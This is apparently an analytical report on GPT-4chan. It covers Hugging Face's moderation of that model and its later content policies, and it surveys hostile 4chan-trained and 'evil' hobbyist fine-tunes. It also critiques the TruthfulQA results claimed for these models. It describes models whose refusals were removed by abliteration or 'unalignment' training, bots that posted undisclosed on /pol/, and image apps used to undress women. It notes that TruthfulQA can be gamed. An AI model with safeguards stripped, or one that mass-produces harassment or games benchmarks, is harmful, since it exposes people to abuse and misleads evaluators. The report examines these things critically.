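After a lot of internal debate, Hugging Face at first decided to leave the model up on two conditions. The model card and the video had to carry clear warnings about the model and about /pol/, and the inference widget, a box on the page for trying a model without downloading it, had to stay off. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, explained the decision in the discussion that KCramer had begun. He called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

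Delangue thought the field could learn from seeing how such a model behaved and compared with others. He mentioned its results on TruthfulQA and suggested that the model might help researchers study parts of the web that already appear in large models' training data.

The condition about the widget did little to reduce the risk. People could still try the model on Kilcher's own website, and one participant in the discussion pointed out that the greater danger was automation. A widget gives its user one response at a time, but anyone with the weights can generate as many posts as their hardware allows. Several participants asked Hugging Face to take the weights down until it had a way to restrict them. One of them wrote that more than a thousand people had already downloaded the model and that bad actors could use it to automate harassment.

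Delangue had said that the company was prioritizing work on a gating feature. Hugging Face then rushed the feature out and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon disabled access altogether. In a notice on the page, it defined misuse as intentionally generating harmful content, such as hate speech or spam, on websites that prohibit bots. Kilcher's trial seems to meet that definition.

By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and several people had made copies available elsewhere. Kurenkov took the number as proof that the downloaders were not academics planning to do research, but the number alone cannot show that. Many of them may have been curious viewers of a popular video, and the count does not show what people did with the file. It does show that the gate came too late to control who had the model.

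These decisions look improvised because Hugging Face had little to base them on. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that the company had no content policy at the time. It introduced one in August 2022, two months after the dispute, and revised it in June 2023. Vee attributes the eventual restriction to the company's terms of service, but when Delangue explained why the model could stay, he gave a judgement about its usefulness and did not cite a rule.

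Gorwa and Veale also explain that such judgements are hard because a model is partly content and partly a tool. GPT-4chan contains content in a fairly literal sense, since it had memorised some of the texts that 4chan users paste into threads. A moderator could treat those texts like an uploaded document. But most of what the model can write does not exist until someone prompts it, and the same weights can produce abuse for a harasser or examples for a hate-speech detector. A moderator cannot read all of a model's output as they would a forum post, and has to judge the model from its weights, its maker's description and whatever samples there is time to generate.

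### The rules since then and how Hugging Face enforces them

In its later *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face said it would consider where a model comes from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it, as well as the model file itself. Each of these would have given moderators something to consider about GPT-4chan. Its data came from /pol/, its maker published a frank warning but also ran undisclosed bots, and the bots were its best-known use.

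Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how models represent people's identities. The current policy is more specific. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the wording as of May 2026 in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Restricted content may include "content promoting discrimination or hate speech" and content involving harassment, bullying or demeaning behaviour. Another clause lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops (ConductAtlas, 2026).

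It is unclear whether these rules would exclude GPT-4chan. Its output plainly includes hate speech, but an uploader could argue that a model offered for research with a careful warning does not promote it. The policy leaves Hugging Face free to decide either way. Unlike in 2022, the company would now have a written rule to cite and a working access gate it could use as a compromise.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing models from the site to create sexual images of children. The company then changed its terms, and a release carried by Medianet (2025) announced the change that November. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), users must now take appropriate steps before uploading to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material".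 If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

The terrorism clause could matter for a model like GPT-4chan. Liang and Reich connected /pol/ with the Buffalo attack, and a model that imitates the board might well praise such attacks if asked. A warning on the model card would probably not count as minimising that risk, though gating access might. The clause does not cover ordinary racist abuse, which was a much larger part of what people objected to.

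Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository (the page that holds a model and its files) opens a public discussion. This lets everyone see the complaint and the uploader's answer, as they could in June 2022, but it also exposes the person who complains. After what happened to Oakden-Rayner, some people might reasonably prefer to report a hateful model in private.

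Hugging Face hosts so many models that it is difficult to do much more by hand. When NVIDIA agreed to buy the company in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive put the number of models on the site at more than 3 million (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). At one minute per model, a reviewer working eight hours every day would need about 17 years to look at them all.

The best evidence on current practice concerns images. In a letter released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan questioned Delangue about findings by the watchdog AI Forensics. Its researchers reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, applications that people can use on Hugging Face through a browser. Only 3 per cent showed signs of moderating their output, and none moderated users' prompts or images. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily edited a photograph of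 a clothed woman to undress her. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

Downloaded models are even harder to supervise than Spaces. A Space runs through Hugging Face's site, so someone could at least place a filter between the user and the model. Once a person has downloaded a text model's weights, Hugging Face cannot see the prompts or answers, so its main chance to intervene is before the download, by removing the model or gating access to it.

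Hugging Face also removes models inconsistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In October the company took down one that its maker had marketed for offensive cyberattacks, but it left similar ones up and did not answer questions about the difference. Most of these models are not hostile in character. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". But Hugging Face struggled here, as it had in 2022, to distinguish between a model that someone could misuse and one that its maker built for misuse.

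### The forecasts of harm

Some of Kilcher's critics expected people to use GPT-4chan, or similar models, to automate harassment and fill online communities with hate. Others thought its posts might push an individual reader towards extremism. Roman Ring, a DeepMind researcher, considered it "not impossible" that this had already happened on /pol/.

Ring's suggestion is almost impossible to test. Someone who read the bots' posts and later became violent would also have read many posts by people, and no one could tell which posts had contributed to the violence. The prediction about harassment is easier to check in principle, because an investigator who found a network of abusive accounts might be able to identify the model that wrote the messages. The 1,400 downloads do not show that anyone used the model for harassment.

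Regulators and researchers have most clearly documented a different kind of abuse of open models. eSafety reports that Australians downloaded models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and used them to make sexual abuse material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. To see what people wanted from such tools, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces without advertising them as sexual. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, 73 per cent of the requests were still sexual. More than 80 per cent of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman, and almost 7 per cent involved a minor.

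These cases support part of Oakden-Rayner's argument by showing that people do use freely available models against others, and that waiting for a named victim before restricting access can be unwise. They also count against Kilcher's test. The harm was not unique to these models, since a skilled person could fake a nude photograph long before they existed, but the models made it easy enough for schoolchildren to do.

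They are weak evidence about hateful text, though. Faking a convincing photograph took skill until models took over most of the work, but anyone can write an insult. A text model mainly gives a harasser volume and variety, and the harasser still needs accounts and a way round the moderators, as Kilcher said. Releasing a hateful text model may therefore add less danger than releasing an image model made for undressing people. But the protection Kilcher saw in website defences may have weakened since 2022, because AI systems can now write the kind of posting software that he found hardest to build.

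Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear that people would use it to automate abuse, but Kurenkov wrote three years later that nobody had used it to cause harm. Similar caution applies to the cyberattack models. Stokel-Walker cites a test in which Anthropic found that the open model GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, and that with its safety restrictions removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate set. These results measure what the model can do when researchers ask it to, but not how often criminals have used it.

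Later events cast doubt on whether a hub can withdraw a model once it has been released. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted some of its models, users uploaded them again to Hugging Face and built a separate website for finding them. A visitor could enter a model's name, its old address or its hash (a short code computed from the file that identifies an exact copy) and get a link to the new location. People had also copied GPT-4chan within days of its release, though with much less organisation. Gating can limit who gets a model if it is in place from the start. Hugging Face added it to GPT-4chan after more than a thousand downloads, and by then it could only make the model harder to find.

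## Hostile fine-tunes published since 2022

GPT-4chan had few direct successors at first. In February 2025, a hobbyist called v2ray released two models trained on 4chan posts, partly because, v2ray said, nobody had made a serious one for a long time. By then, other hobbyists had begun publishing models, mostly on Hugging Face, that they described as angry, negative or evil. Nearly all the information about these models comes from their model cards, the pages where makers describe their own work. Many of the cards are part advertisement and part joke, so they show what the makers wanted more reliably than how the models behave.

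### Imitations of 4chan

v2ray, in *GPT4chan Series Release*, describes one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 24 billion. The smaller started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the larger from Mistral Small, in both cases the base model. v2ray therefore took the same route as Kilcher. A prompt begins with the short name of a board, and the model then writes numbered posts in that board's manner.

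The data consist mostly of posts from 2023 and, unlike Kilcher's, leave out /pol/. Hine and colleagues found hate terms a little over half as common on two other boards as on /pol/, and the same should hold for the models' output if v2ray's boards are similar. v2ray, who recommends 4chan for its "coherent replies and nice topics", seems to have wanted a lively forum and accepted the rudeness that came with it, so these are hostile fine-tunes only in a loose sense.

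v2ray also used much less text than Kilcher. The dataset, which v2ray published as *4chan*, has 50,800 rows, each apparently one thread. According to v2ray's card for *GPT4chan 8B*, training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 examples. That makes 256,000 examples, or about five passes through the data, whereas Kilcher made a single pass through nearly 3.4 million threads. v2ray trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves more memory by keeping the frozen base model in compressed form.

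Among other things, v2ray suggests that people could study 4chan by questioning the models. This might give a quick first impression, but training for five passes over a small collection makes a model more likely to repeat particular threads. Anyone who wants to know how often 4chan users say something can count it in the published posts.

v2ray limits the models to research and asks users to moderate the output before they put it online. The terms on the card are mostly a joke. Users agree to "donate your soul" and promise not to use the model for "Dead internet theory", the idea that bots write most of what appears online. That promise is the nearest thing in the terms to a ban on repeating Kilcher's trial, and it is hard to imagine it stopping anyone. The larger model has the same terms, and in 2026 v2ray's *GPT4chan-24B* was still on Hugging Face.

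frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a closer remake of the original. frzr-labs trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B base model on more than 2 million /pol/ threads from the archive that Kilcher had used. It says it first renumbered the posts in each thread from 1 upwards and changed the citations to match, so that the model could learn which post answers which without having to copy long post numbers. Because it wanted a large collection, frzr-labs kept threads that make little sense without their images, and it suspects that this made the model less coherent.

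The terms for Yotsuba cover much of what Kilcher's critics had asked for in 2022. Users may not show the model's output, by hand or with a bot, to people who have not agreed to see it. Only researchers, institutions and safety teams whose credentials frzr-labs can verify may download the weights. These are serious restrictions, but frzr-labs also runs a website for trying the model. Restricting access to its version of the dataset also achieves little, because the original archive is public.

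Chan-0.6B has a tenth as many parameters as GPT-J and can run on an ordinary laptop. Local-Axiom-AI made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on about 200 million tokens of text from public 4chan boards. Featherless, a company that sells access to open models, says in its listing *Chan-0.6B* that the maker did not filter the text for offensive words or quality, or remove duplicates. The model's stated purpose is to mimic informal and often toxic conversation.

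These models sound more like a crowd of posters than a single character. In *danube3-4b-4chan-hesoyam-2510*, adamo1139 describes an attempt to get a single speaker out of similar data. The first step was to train a four-billion-parameter base model on text meant to make the usual assistant phrases less likely. One pass through filtered threads from several 4chan boards then added slang, and three passes through a chat dataset taught the model to converse with one person. The user chooses a setting by naming a board, such as /pol/ or one for technology or the paranormal. The result probably depends heavily on the chat stage, which can either preserve the forum's manner or train much of it away.

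### Relief from cheerfulness

Chat models tend to encourage their users, sound optimistic and steer stories towards kindness. Hobbyists call this positivity bias. It comes at least partly from training that rewards polite and supportive answers. People who use models for fiction find it especially annoying because their villains keep relenting.

A prolific maker of fine-tunes who goes by SicariusSicariiStuff tried to correct this in January 2025 with *Negative_LLAMA_70B*. The examples given of its success are modest. A character on a long journey gets tired and has sore legs, and a character might hit the user without being told to if the user seriously angers them.

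Negative_LLAMA_70B is SicariusSicariiStuff's fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. It barely counts as a hostile fine-tune, because SicariusSicariiStuff wanted "slightly darker undertones" in stories but did not want the model to produce morbid material unprompted. More than half of the training text came from books. The rest included role-play that SicariusSicariiStuff had corrected by hand, and Wikipedia material on controversial topics to make the model refuse less. SicariusSicariiStuff left out toxic-dpo, a set of preference pairs, and other "morbid unalignment datasets". Unalignment in this community mostly means training a model to stop refusing, so even data with "toxic" in the name doesn't necessarily make a model hostile.

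The following month TheDrummer released a nastier model, *Fallen Llama 3.3 R1 70B v1*. TheDrummer calls it an "evil tune" of a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Llama 3.3 to reason in writing before it answers. It is supposed to be free of censorship and positivity, and "capable of spouting vitriolic tokens when prompted". TheDrummer does not describe the training data. The model card includes praise from a few users. One reports "being threatened in all sorts of new ways" and calls it therapeutic. Another reports finally being able to play an evil villain without the heroes trying to turn the character into Dr. Doofenshmirtz, a harmless, bungling villain from a children's cartoon.

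The word "Fallen" in a model's name is not enough to show that the model is hostile. TheDrummer published another "Fallen" model in June 2025, which Featherless' *Fallen-Llama-3.3-70B-v1* (2025) describes as a model for general text, without mentioning vitriol.

TheDrummer also hoped that the evil tune would make good "mergefuel", meaning an ingredient for other models. Merging combines the weights of finished models without any further training. In the simplest case, each matrix of the new model is a weighted average of the matching matrices in two old ones:

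W = (1 − t) W₁ + t W₂

When t is 0.5, each parent contributes equally. This usually works only if the parents are fine-tunes of the same model, because otherwise the numbers in matching positions have unrelated functions. Hobbyists also use more elaborate formulas based on a similar idea.

Merging gives makers a reason to publish a model that is more hostile than most people would want to talk to, because an extreme model should noticeably affect a merge even as a small share of it. The maker of *Negative Drummer* liked Negative_LLAMA_70B but found its prose dry, so they merged it with Anubis, a wordier and more cheerful model by TheDrummer, expecting the two biases to balance. SicariusSicariiStuff counted more than 400 merges that used Negative_LLAMA_70B, of which about 300 were still online in 2026.

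The results are hard to predict. KaraKaraWitch made *Llama MagicalGirl* by merging Negative_LLAMA_70B with several other models, and warns that it "can get quite offensive and dark" without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The offensiveness may have come from one of the other models or from the combination. A simple instruction apparently helps a good deal, which suggests that the model's default manner is easy to override.

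### Rude assistants

Some makers want the insults for their own sake. Featherless' *SMaxxxer-v1-70b* (2024) describes a "meme model" with the personality of an "angry hobo", which ChuckMcSneed made in January 2024 by merging four models. SicariusSicariiStuff's more ambitious Assistant_Pepe models are named after the cartoon frog that 4chan users adopted as a mascot. SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) gives the goal as "maximize helpfulness + shitposting, while reducing positivity". Shitposting is deliberately silly or provocative posting. The model is meant to mock a user's foolish question and then answer it properly.

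Assistant_Pepe comes in three sizes. Featherless lists the 8B model as published on 14 January 2026 (*Assistant_Pepe_8B*, 2026), the 70B model on 23 March and the 32B model on 2 May. Their training data came at least partly from 4chan. Featherless sells access to all three, so people can use them without owning the expensive hardware that the larger two require.

The 32B model was difficult to fine-tune. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which hobbyists consider stubborn and dry. In *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026), SicariusSicariiStuff recalls wanting to abandon the project several times, reports that they "had to push very hard" to remove the original model's habits, and estimates that renting the computers would have cost well into four figures. Kilcher reported no comparable struggle with GPT-J, but GPT-J was a base model with no assistant manner to remove. SicariusSicariiStuff also wanted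 wit and good prose, so some of the effort may have gone into those rather than into rudeness.

### Rudeness, obedience and ill will

TheDrummer claims only that Fallen Llama produces vitriol "when prompted", and the users who enjoyed its threats seem to have been playing out stories. The model may be pleasant otherwise. To find out whether it is hostile outside a story, someone would have to give it ordinary questions that don't involve playing a villain.

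According to its maker, SicariusSicariiStuff, Assistant_Pepe is rude by default. The maker says that the 32B model mocks both the user and itself, and that it needs no system prompt because its persona is "baked into the weights". As described, the persona is hostile, but the model is also meant to be obedient. In the model card's prompt template, the model's job is to "fulfill the will of thy user".

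SicariusSicariiStuff's own ratings suggest that rudeness and willingness to answer are separate traits. On a scale where 10 means completely uncensored, the 70B model gets 9.5, the 8B model 8.8 and the 32B model only 7.5, yet the 32B model is "possibly more unhinged and degenerate" than the other two. A model can apparently swear at its user and still refuse a request, and one with its refusals removed can answer anything in a neutral tone. These are one person's informal ratings, but if the traits are separate, a test that treats a lack of refusals as a sign of malice could mislabel a neutral model as hostile.

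Wishing people harm is a different trait from rudeness. A malicious model might give a sick person dangerous advice in a kind voice, while a rude one might call the person an idiot and tell them to see a doctor. None of the hobbyists' model cards gives evidence that its model tries to hurt users across ordinary requests, and most of the makers would regard such a model as a failure, because they want help with code or stories. The models that imitate 4chan may well write posts that wish people dead, since some 4chan users do, but the next post in the thread may ridicule the idea. The hostility in the output is real, but it doesn't come from a single, consistently hostile speaker.

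### Demand for the models

Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded a model in the past month. The counts below come from different dates in 2025 and 2026, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Starting model | Downloads in one month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4chan 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 107 |
| Yotsuba | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 |
| Negative_LLAMA_70B | Llama 3.3 70B | about 1,010 |
| Fallen Llama 3.3 R1 70B | DeepSeek's R1 model on Llama 3.3 | 1,064 |
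| Assistant_Pepe_8B | altered version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 8B | 388 |
| Assistant_Pepe_32B | Qwen3-32B | 454 |

The figure for Negative_LLAMA_70B comes from emdiet's collection *Path to AGI* in early 2025, and the figure for Assistant_Pepe_8B comes from *Favorite Models*, a user's annotated list. Yotsuba's count is probably low because access to the model is gated, though visitors to the website also have less need to download it.

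All of these numbers are small. GPT-4chan, helped by a popular video, passed 1,400 downloads within days. The list of favourites also includes a version of Google's Gemma 3 altered to stop refusing, which had 3,660 downloads, over nine times as many as Assistant_Pepe_8B. One user's list is a poor sample, but it fits the impression that many more people want an obedient model than an abusive one. Still, there is enough demand for nastiness that the *UEI Leaderboard*, a hobbyist ranking, has an "Evil" column beside those for intelligence and creativity.

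The download counts leave out much of the models' use. Many hobbyists run compressed copies made by other people, one of which TheDrummer recommends, and Featherless customers use the models without downloading anything. Some downloads probably came from curiosity, as with GPT-4chan, and the counts are not evidence of what a model writes. The user who compiled the list of favourites calls Assistant_Pepe_8B "great for producing unhinged output", which is about the nearest thing to an outside opinion of its behaviour on these pages. To learn how often any of these models is hostile, a researcher would have to give the same set of prompts to it and to the model it was fine-tuned from, then score both sets of answers.

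### The claim that Assistant_Pepe outperforms its base models

SicariusSicariiStuff, the maker of the Assistant_Pepe models, claims that training on 4chan text made them more capable. AI-Radar's *The Unexpected Experiment*, a news summary, reports that both the 8B and the 70B model outperformed their base versions, and that the maker considers this "quite rare". Such a gain would be surprising because fine-tuning for style often reduces a model's general ability.

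The main evidence for the 70B model comes from the *UGI Leaderboard*, where UGI stands for "Uncensored General Intelligence". The leaderboard's operator tested the model independently after its release. SicariusSicariiStuff reports these scores on NatInt, the part of the test that the card treats as a measure of raw intelligence:

| Model | NatInt score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2411) | 36.21 |
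| Assistant_Pepe_70B | 35.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 31.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 30.87 |

SicariusSicariiStuff calls the two Llama models "base", but they are chat models in the usual sense. Assistant_Pepe_70B beats them by about 4 points, or 12 to 14 per cent. It also had the highest overall UGI score among 70B models.

The overall rank is weak evidence of ability because the leaderboard rewards willingness to answer. An earlier model by SicariusSicariiStuff, Negative_LLAMA_70B, also ranked first among 70B models, with a score of 51.5 in January 2025, but its maker was "pretty sure" that the Llama model it was based on was smarter.

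The NatInt gap is harder to dismiss, though refusals could account for some of it. In an older discussion, *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the leaderboard's author planned to add more questions unrelated to censorship to make the intelligence ranking "much more accurate", so the ranking at that time must have partly reflected what models were willing to discuss. If NatInt still has some of that problem, a model that almost never refuses would gain a few points over Llama without knowing more.

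SicariusSicariiStuff was more impressed by Assistant_Pepe_70B's answers to two trick questions. One asks how a man without limbs washes his hands, and the other asks whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash his car. The man has no hands, and the car has to be at the car wash. The model got both right on the first try. SicariusSicariiStuff says the starting model could not, that the training data did not contain the answers, and that even leading models in March 2026 occasionally got at least one wrong.

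If the answers were absent from the data, the model did not simply memorise them during fine-tuning. But there are only two questions, and the second offers a choice between two answers, so a guess has an even chance. SicariusSicariiStuff had also made several versions of the 70B model and chose this one because it showed "significant lateral thinking". When a maker tries k versions and each has a probability p of getting both questions right, the chance that at least one succeeds is

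1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a version answers the first question correctly one time in five and the second half the time, then p, the chance that it answers both correctly, is 0.1. With five versions, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but they show how one of several ordinary models could stand out by chance. SicariusSicariiStuff also advertises that the model's answers vary greatly between attempts, which makes a single attempt even less informative. Asking every version and the starting model each question a hundred times would have been an easy and much better test.

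Results at the other sizes give the claim little support. SicariusSicariiStuff says that a 32B version trained on the same data never got both questions right. The 70B card lists Qwen 2.5 as that version's starting model, but the 32B model published in May started from Qwen3, so one card may be wrong or the maker may have tried both. The maker concedes that the published 32B model may be worse at coding than the 8B one. If 4chan text improved reasoning by itself, some improvement would be likely at 32B too, though the effect could depend on the starting model.

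AI-Radar's *4chan e llm dati sporchi possono migliorare le consegne* reports that the 8B model outperformed NVIDIA's Nemotron. But SicariusSicariiStuff started from a version of Nemotron whose refusals they had already removed by "abliteration", which, as Featherless' *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct_Abliterated* (2026) explains, edits the weights to disable the mechanism behind refusals. A comparison with NVIDIA's original therefore mixes the effect of that edit with the effect of the new training. Comparing the 8B model with the abliterated version has a different weakness, because abliteration can damage a model slightly, and further training on almost any decent text might repair the damage.

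SicariusSicariiStuff also trained the models to be helpful, so even a real improvement might not come from the 4chan data. To isolate the effect of that data, someone would have to train the same starting model twice with the same assistant data, adding 4chan text in one run and the same amount of text from a politer forum in the other. SicariusSicariiStuff has not published such a comparison.

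## Tests of whether imageboard data makes a model more truthful or capable

Kilcher credited 4chan text with improving a model before SicariusSicariiStuff did. In his June 2022 video, he said that "fine-tuning on 4chan officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). In the model card he posted as ykilcher, he wrote more soberly that GPT-4chan "does significantly outperform GPT-J (and GPT-3)" on the TruthfulQA benchmark.

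### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to predict text from the web may well answer "seven years of bad luck", because people often write that. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood. They expected models that predict text better to produce more of these falsehoods. The largest model in each family they tested was generally less truthful than the smaller ones.

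The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the model writes an answer and a judge decides whether it asserts anything false. In the other, which is multiple choice, software computes the probability the model gives each prepared answer as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options. In the simplest version, the model gets a question right if the one true answer has the highest probability. Most questions have four or five prepared answers, and random guessing would score 22.6 per cent.

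GPT-4chan scored 22.5 per cent on this version. The standard error follows from the number of questions:

√(0.225 × 0.775 / 817) ≈ 0.015

That is 1.5 percentage points, so the score is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-J scored slightly lower still.

Kilcher used "significantly" to mean only that the difference between the two models exceeded the standard errors, which is a lenient test. If he required a gap larger than the sum of both standard errors, two equally good models with independent errors would still differ by that much about 16 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because both models answered the same questions and are likely to miss many of the same ones. But Kilcher compared them on a range of benchmarks, which made it more likely that at least one "significant" result would appear by chance.

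The comparison with GPT-3 is even less informative. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions, then wrote 380 more without testing them. On written answers to the full set, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.21 out of 1 and GPT-J's was 0.26. On the 380 untested questions, both scored between 0.28 and 0.29. Nearly all of GPT-J's lead therefore came from the questions selected to be hard for GPT-3. GPT-4chan started from GPT-J, so it could beat GPT-3 on this benchmark without learning anything useful from 4chan.

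### Forgetting as an explanation

Kurenkov argued in The Gradient that GPT-4chan had most likely forgotten some misconceptions and was answering more randomly. Because GPT-J scored below chance, random answers would be an improvement. If a model scores s, chance is c, and training turns a share f of its answers into random guesses, the new score is

(1 − f)s + fc

If a model scores 18 per cent on a test where chance is 22 per cent, making half its answers random would raise its score to 20 per cent, though it would have learned nothing. Forgetting alone can raise the score only as far as chance. Kurenkov expected that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would raise its score even more than fine-tuning it on 4chan.

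GPT-4chan scored almost exactly what a model that had forgotten everything would score. It cannot have forgotten everything, since it wrote coherent posts about politics, but it may have lost whatever made GPT-J prefer the popular wrong answers. The wording of the prepared answers could also have affected the score, because they are all in tidy prose and a model tuned to forum slang might rank them differently for reasons unrelated to their content.

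Lin and colleagues had already written control questions that could separate these explanations. They changed one to three words in their original questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these. GPT-4chan should do worse than GPT-J on the controls if it had merely forgotten things, and at least as well if it had become more truthful. A breakdown by category would also help, because a small overall gain could hide a loss on conspiracy theories and a larger gain on proverbs. One of the benchmark's questions asks who really caused the 9/11 attacks, and it would be surprising if three years of /pol/ posts improved a model's answer to that.

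### Irrelevant answers

GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J when it had to write its own answers. However, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts, as does a true statement that does not answer the question. When they asked whether the politician Ted Cruz has a secret identity, a smaller GPT-3 model replied that Cruz is a Republican senator from Texas, which counted as true. The largest GPT-3 replied that he is the Zodiac Killer. GPT-4chan produced many insults that make no factual claim, and these would presumably count as truthful too.

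For this reason, Lin and colleagues also rated whether each answer was informative. The second rating changes the picture a good deal:

| Answers from | Parameters | True (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with internet access | | 94 | 87 |
| GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 175 billion | 58.1 | 21.4 |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 60 million | 58.0 | 8.0 |
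| GPT-3, smallest version | 350 million | 37.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 |

UnifiedQA's smallest version has a hundredth of GPT-J's parameters and gives more than twice as many true answers, but fewer than one in ten of its answers are both true and informative. GPT-J gives more true answers than GPT-3, but not more that are both true and informative. We can therefore learn little about GPT-4chan from a gain on truth alone, because a model that gives off-topic answers would make the same gain.

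Kurenkov also objected to the automatic judge that people often use to score written answers. The judge is a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to label answers true or false, and it may mislabel 4chan posts because they look very different from the answers it was trained on. This objection is weaker than the others, because the judge agreed with human ratings about 90 per cent of the time on a family of models left out of its training. But a 10 per cent error rate is large enough to create or hide a gain of a few points.

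### The reply that the benchmark is flawed

Kilcher answered that he had meant to expose the benchmark's flaws. Kurenkov wrote that, as far as he knew, Kilcher had not presented this interpretation anywhere. Kurenkov's comment seems too harsh, because Fortune reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark's shortcomings, and Vee describes him as criticising it when he presented the experiment. "Officially, definitively, and measurably" also sounds like a joke mocking the benchmark. But on 5 June, Kilcher responded to the charge that he had designed a model to produce harmful content by tweeting that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 by standard benchmarks, which does not defend the model if the benchmark is broken.

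GPT-4chan's result is a partly valid criticism of TruthfulQA and made a limitation of the benchmark famous, but the criticism was not very new. Lin and colleagues had already written that a model could get a perfect truth score by answering "No comment" to everything, and that a good score would not show that a model is truthful on other tasks.

Others later found more striking examples. Henk717's *I broke TruthQA by accident, should it be counted in the avg?* describes a model trained from scratch only on chat messages from a Discord server. It could answer only in broken sentences about KoboldAI, a program for running language models, yet it beat Meta's far larger Llama-65B on the benchmark. This supports Kurenkov's explanation, since a model that has never learned the popular misconceptions has no bias toward them.

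*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports a different flaw in the benchmark. A simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice questions by using patterns in the answer choices, without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a new multiple-choice version. GPT-4chan did not benefit much from such patterns, as it scored no better than chance.

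### Detecting toxic text by comparing two models

Kilcher had also proposed detecting toxic text by the difference between its log-probabilities under GPT-4chan and GPT-J. The subtraction is necessary because any long or unusual passage has a low probability under both models. With invented numbers, the method might work like this:

| Passage | Log-probability under GPT-4chan | Log-probability under GPT-J | Difference |
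|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence from a town council's minutes | −36 | −30 | −6 |
| An insult aimed at an ethnic group | −29 | −38 | +9 |
| A harmless joke in the board's slang | −33 | −41 | +8 |

A difference of 9 means the insult is about 8,100 times (e⁹) as probable under GPT-4chan as under GPT-J. The joke scores almost as high, though it isn't toxic. Statistically, this kind of difference is the best possible evidence for deciding which of two models produced a text, but it indicates toxicity only to the extent that toxicity is what distinguishes /pol/ from the rest of the web.

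The method has an advantage over lists of hate terms. Kilcher's training data cover September 2016, so GPT-4chan could have learned which sentences use "google" as an insult. It would be less reliable on codes that users invented after November 2019, when the data end, and it would probably give a low score to a politely worded threat.

Replacing GPT-J with a model fine-tuned on a friendlier forum could reduce the problem with slang. Both models would then assign fairly high probability to informal writing, and more of the remaining difference between them would come from hostility.

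### Adding 4chan text to pretraining

GPT-4chan's benchmark scores reflect both 4chan's content and further training on a narrow set of text, and the two effects can't be separated. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled experiment, but on a different question. They tested whether a model trained on some toxic text from the start would be easier to make polite afterwards.

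Their reasoning begins with how models store concepts. A common view is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a unit vector, so entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with twelve concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became much less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They suspected the same applies to toxicity. If a model has had little toxic text to learn from, its toxicity direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too.

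To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the same /pol/ archive that Kilcher had used. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points while keeping the amount of clean text constant, and trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

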